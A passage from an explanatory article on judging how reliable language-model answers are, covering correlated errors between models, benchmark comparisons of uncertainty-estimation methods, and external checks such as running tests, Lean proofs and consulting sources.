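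Now suppose both models are wrong on 20% of questions, because some questions are hard for any model, and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those. They are both right on 60% of all questions and agree on a wrong option on 12%, so a shared answer is right only 83% of the time. The error rate among their shared answers has almost tripled, although neither model has become less accurate.

The 60% is realistic. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Ding found similar rates between GPT-4.1 and models from a different company, on 46 science questions:

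| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's preference for certain option letters. The result for Opus could still be due to chance. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that their method underestimates uncertainty when the models have similar training data.

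Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. This can be compatible with Ding and Kim's result, because the percentage includes questions that Llama answered correctly, while Ding and Kim counted only questions that both models got wrong. For instance, if Llama were wrong on 16% of the questions and repeated Qwen's error in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. A second model can therefore catch many errors by answering correctly, but when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than they would if their errors were independent.

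### Comparing the methods

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's text output. They used four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini) and 500 questions from each of four datasets, three with free-text answers and one with multiple-choice answers. Methods that sample repeatedly got five samples. These averages for the free-text questions cover all four models:

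| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after reasoning, one response | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Stated probabilities for several answers (VPD), one response | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| The same, averaged over five responses | 0.825 | 0.086 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.156 |
| Rephrased questions (SPUQ) | 0.776 | 0.145 |
| Discussion among ten agents (Collab) | 0.787 | 0.161 |
| Stated confidence under varied prompts (SteerConf) | 0.826 | 0.162 |
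| Consistency and rival answers (DiNCo) | 0.817 | 0.127 |

The calibration errors for semantic entropy depend on a rescaling to probabilities, for which Wang and Zhang set aside 50 labelled questions per dataset.

VPD asks the model to list several possible answers, including "none of the above", and give them probabilities that sum to 1. This forces the model to compare alternatives instead of rating a single answer. The probabilities from just one such response ranked answers slightly better than semantic entropy computed from five samples.

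SteerConf and DiNCo both combine the model's stated confidence with the agreement among its answers. SteerConf asks for an answer and a confidence under prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. It then multiplies together the average confidence, a measure of how steady that confidence is across prompts, and the share of prompts that produced the most common answer. DiNCo lowers the stated confidence when the model also gives high confidence to contradictory answers, then averages the result with a self-consistency score.

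No method was best everywhere. SteerConf ranked answers best on HotpotQA, DiNCo ranked them best on questions about a conversation, and VPD with five responses did best overall on trivia. Hybrids did well under most conditions. On the conversation questions, GPT-5-mini was right 96% of the time, yet its calibration error with SteerConf was 0.44. Because the model made so few errors, nearly all of that calibration error must be underconfidence. On the multiple-choice questions, methods that compare the available options had a clearer advantage.

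Another large comparison, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger support for measuring agreement. It tested 21 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models, using trivia, school mathematics and programming. The two best methods overall, Deg and EigV, both measure agreement among samples. Deg uses the average similarity between pairs of answers, and EigV estimates how many different meanings the answers contain. In Wang and Zhang's tests, Deg and EigV had AUROCs of 0.782 and 0.776, slightly better than semantic entropy but below the best hybrids.

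These results are compatible with the failures described earlier, because an average AUROC can be high when most errors vary between samples, even if the score detects none of the errors that every sample repeats. Someone choosing a method for a particular task should therefore look at the labelled errors that the method rates as most certain, as well as its average AUROC.

Agreement between answers can also be used to save computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree enough. The rule used an average of 20 samples per question instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often. More samples would rarely have changed the majority answer, whether or not it was right.

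### Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion

A model's evaluation of its own answer is not independent evidence that the answer is correct. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured how consistently ten frontier models applied 491 concepts when writing an answer and when later evaluating it. In a clinical test, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes. This correlation across only ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a reason not to treat a favourable self-evaluation as confirmation.

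Users can check some answers in ways that don't depend on any model's judgement. Each kind of check confirms something specific, which is usually not enough to show that the answer is right.

**Running code** shows what a program does on the inputs someone tries. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It gives the right result for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but fails for 1900, which was not a leap year. Passing the first three tests shows only that the function is right for those three years. If the inputs are random draws from actual use, the binomial limit on the error rate applies here too, but it gives little information about how the program handles rare inputs or inputs an attacker chooses to make it fail.

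The expected results also need to come from outside the model. If the same model writes the function and the tests, both may treat 1900 as a leap year, and the tests would not catch the error.

Trying many programs on the same tests weakens the evidence those tests provide, just as trying many thresholds on one calibration set does, so it is best to hold back some tests for checking the final program.

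**Checking a proof** can give much stronger assurance. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and rules, so it doesn't matter how confident the model was or how it found the proof. The check covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure it expresses the original question. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may be true but not the one the user meant.

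A rejected proof doesn't show that the theorem is false, because the proof may only have a gap. Simpler checks have similar limits. Substituting x = 2 into x² − 5x + 6 = 0 confirms that 2 is a solution, but not that it is the only one (3 is another).

**Consulting a source** shows whether a document supports the answer. If a model gives a company's revenue, a user can compare the figure with the company's accounts. A match shows that the model reported the accounts correctly, but the accounts may still be wrong or out of date. Ten websites that copied the same mistake provide no more evidence than one. An answer may also be true even if the user can't find a source for it.

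A program can check an exact number or quotation against a source. If another language model decides whether a passage supports a claim, the check still depends on a model's judgment, and that model can make the same error of interpretation as the first.

Many answers need more than one check. Suppose a model reports that a company's profit rose by 12%. The rise from 50 million to 56 million can be checked against the accounts, and the percentage with a calculator, but a person still has to decide whether the question was about profit before or after tax. Other answers, such as a medical prognosis, have no external check at the time of the decision. Once the outcomes are known, these answers can serve as labelled cases for measuring how often similar answers are right.
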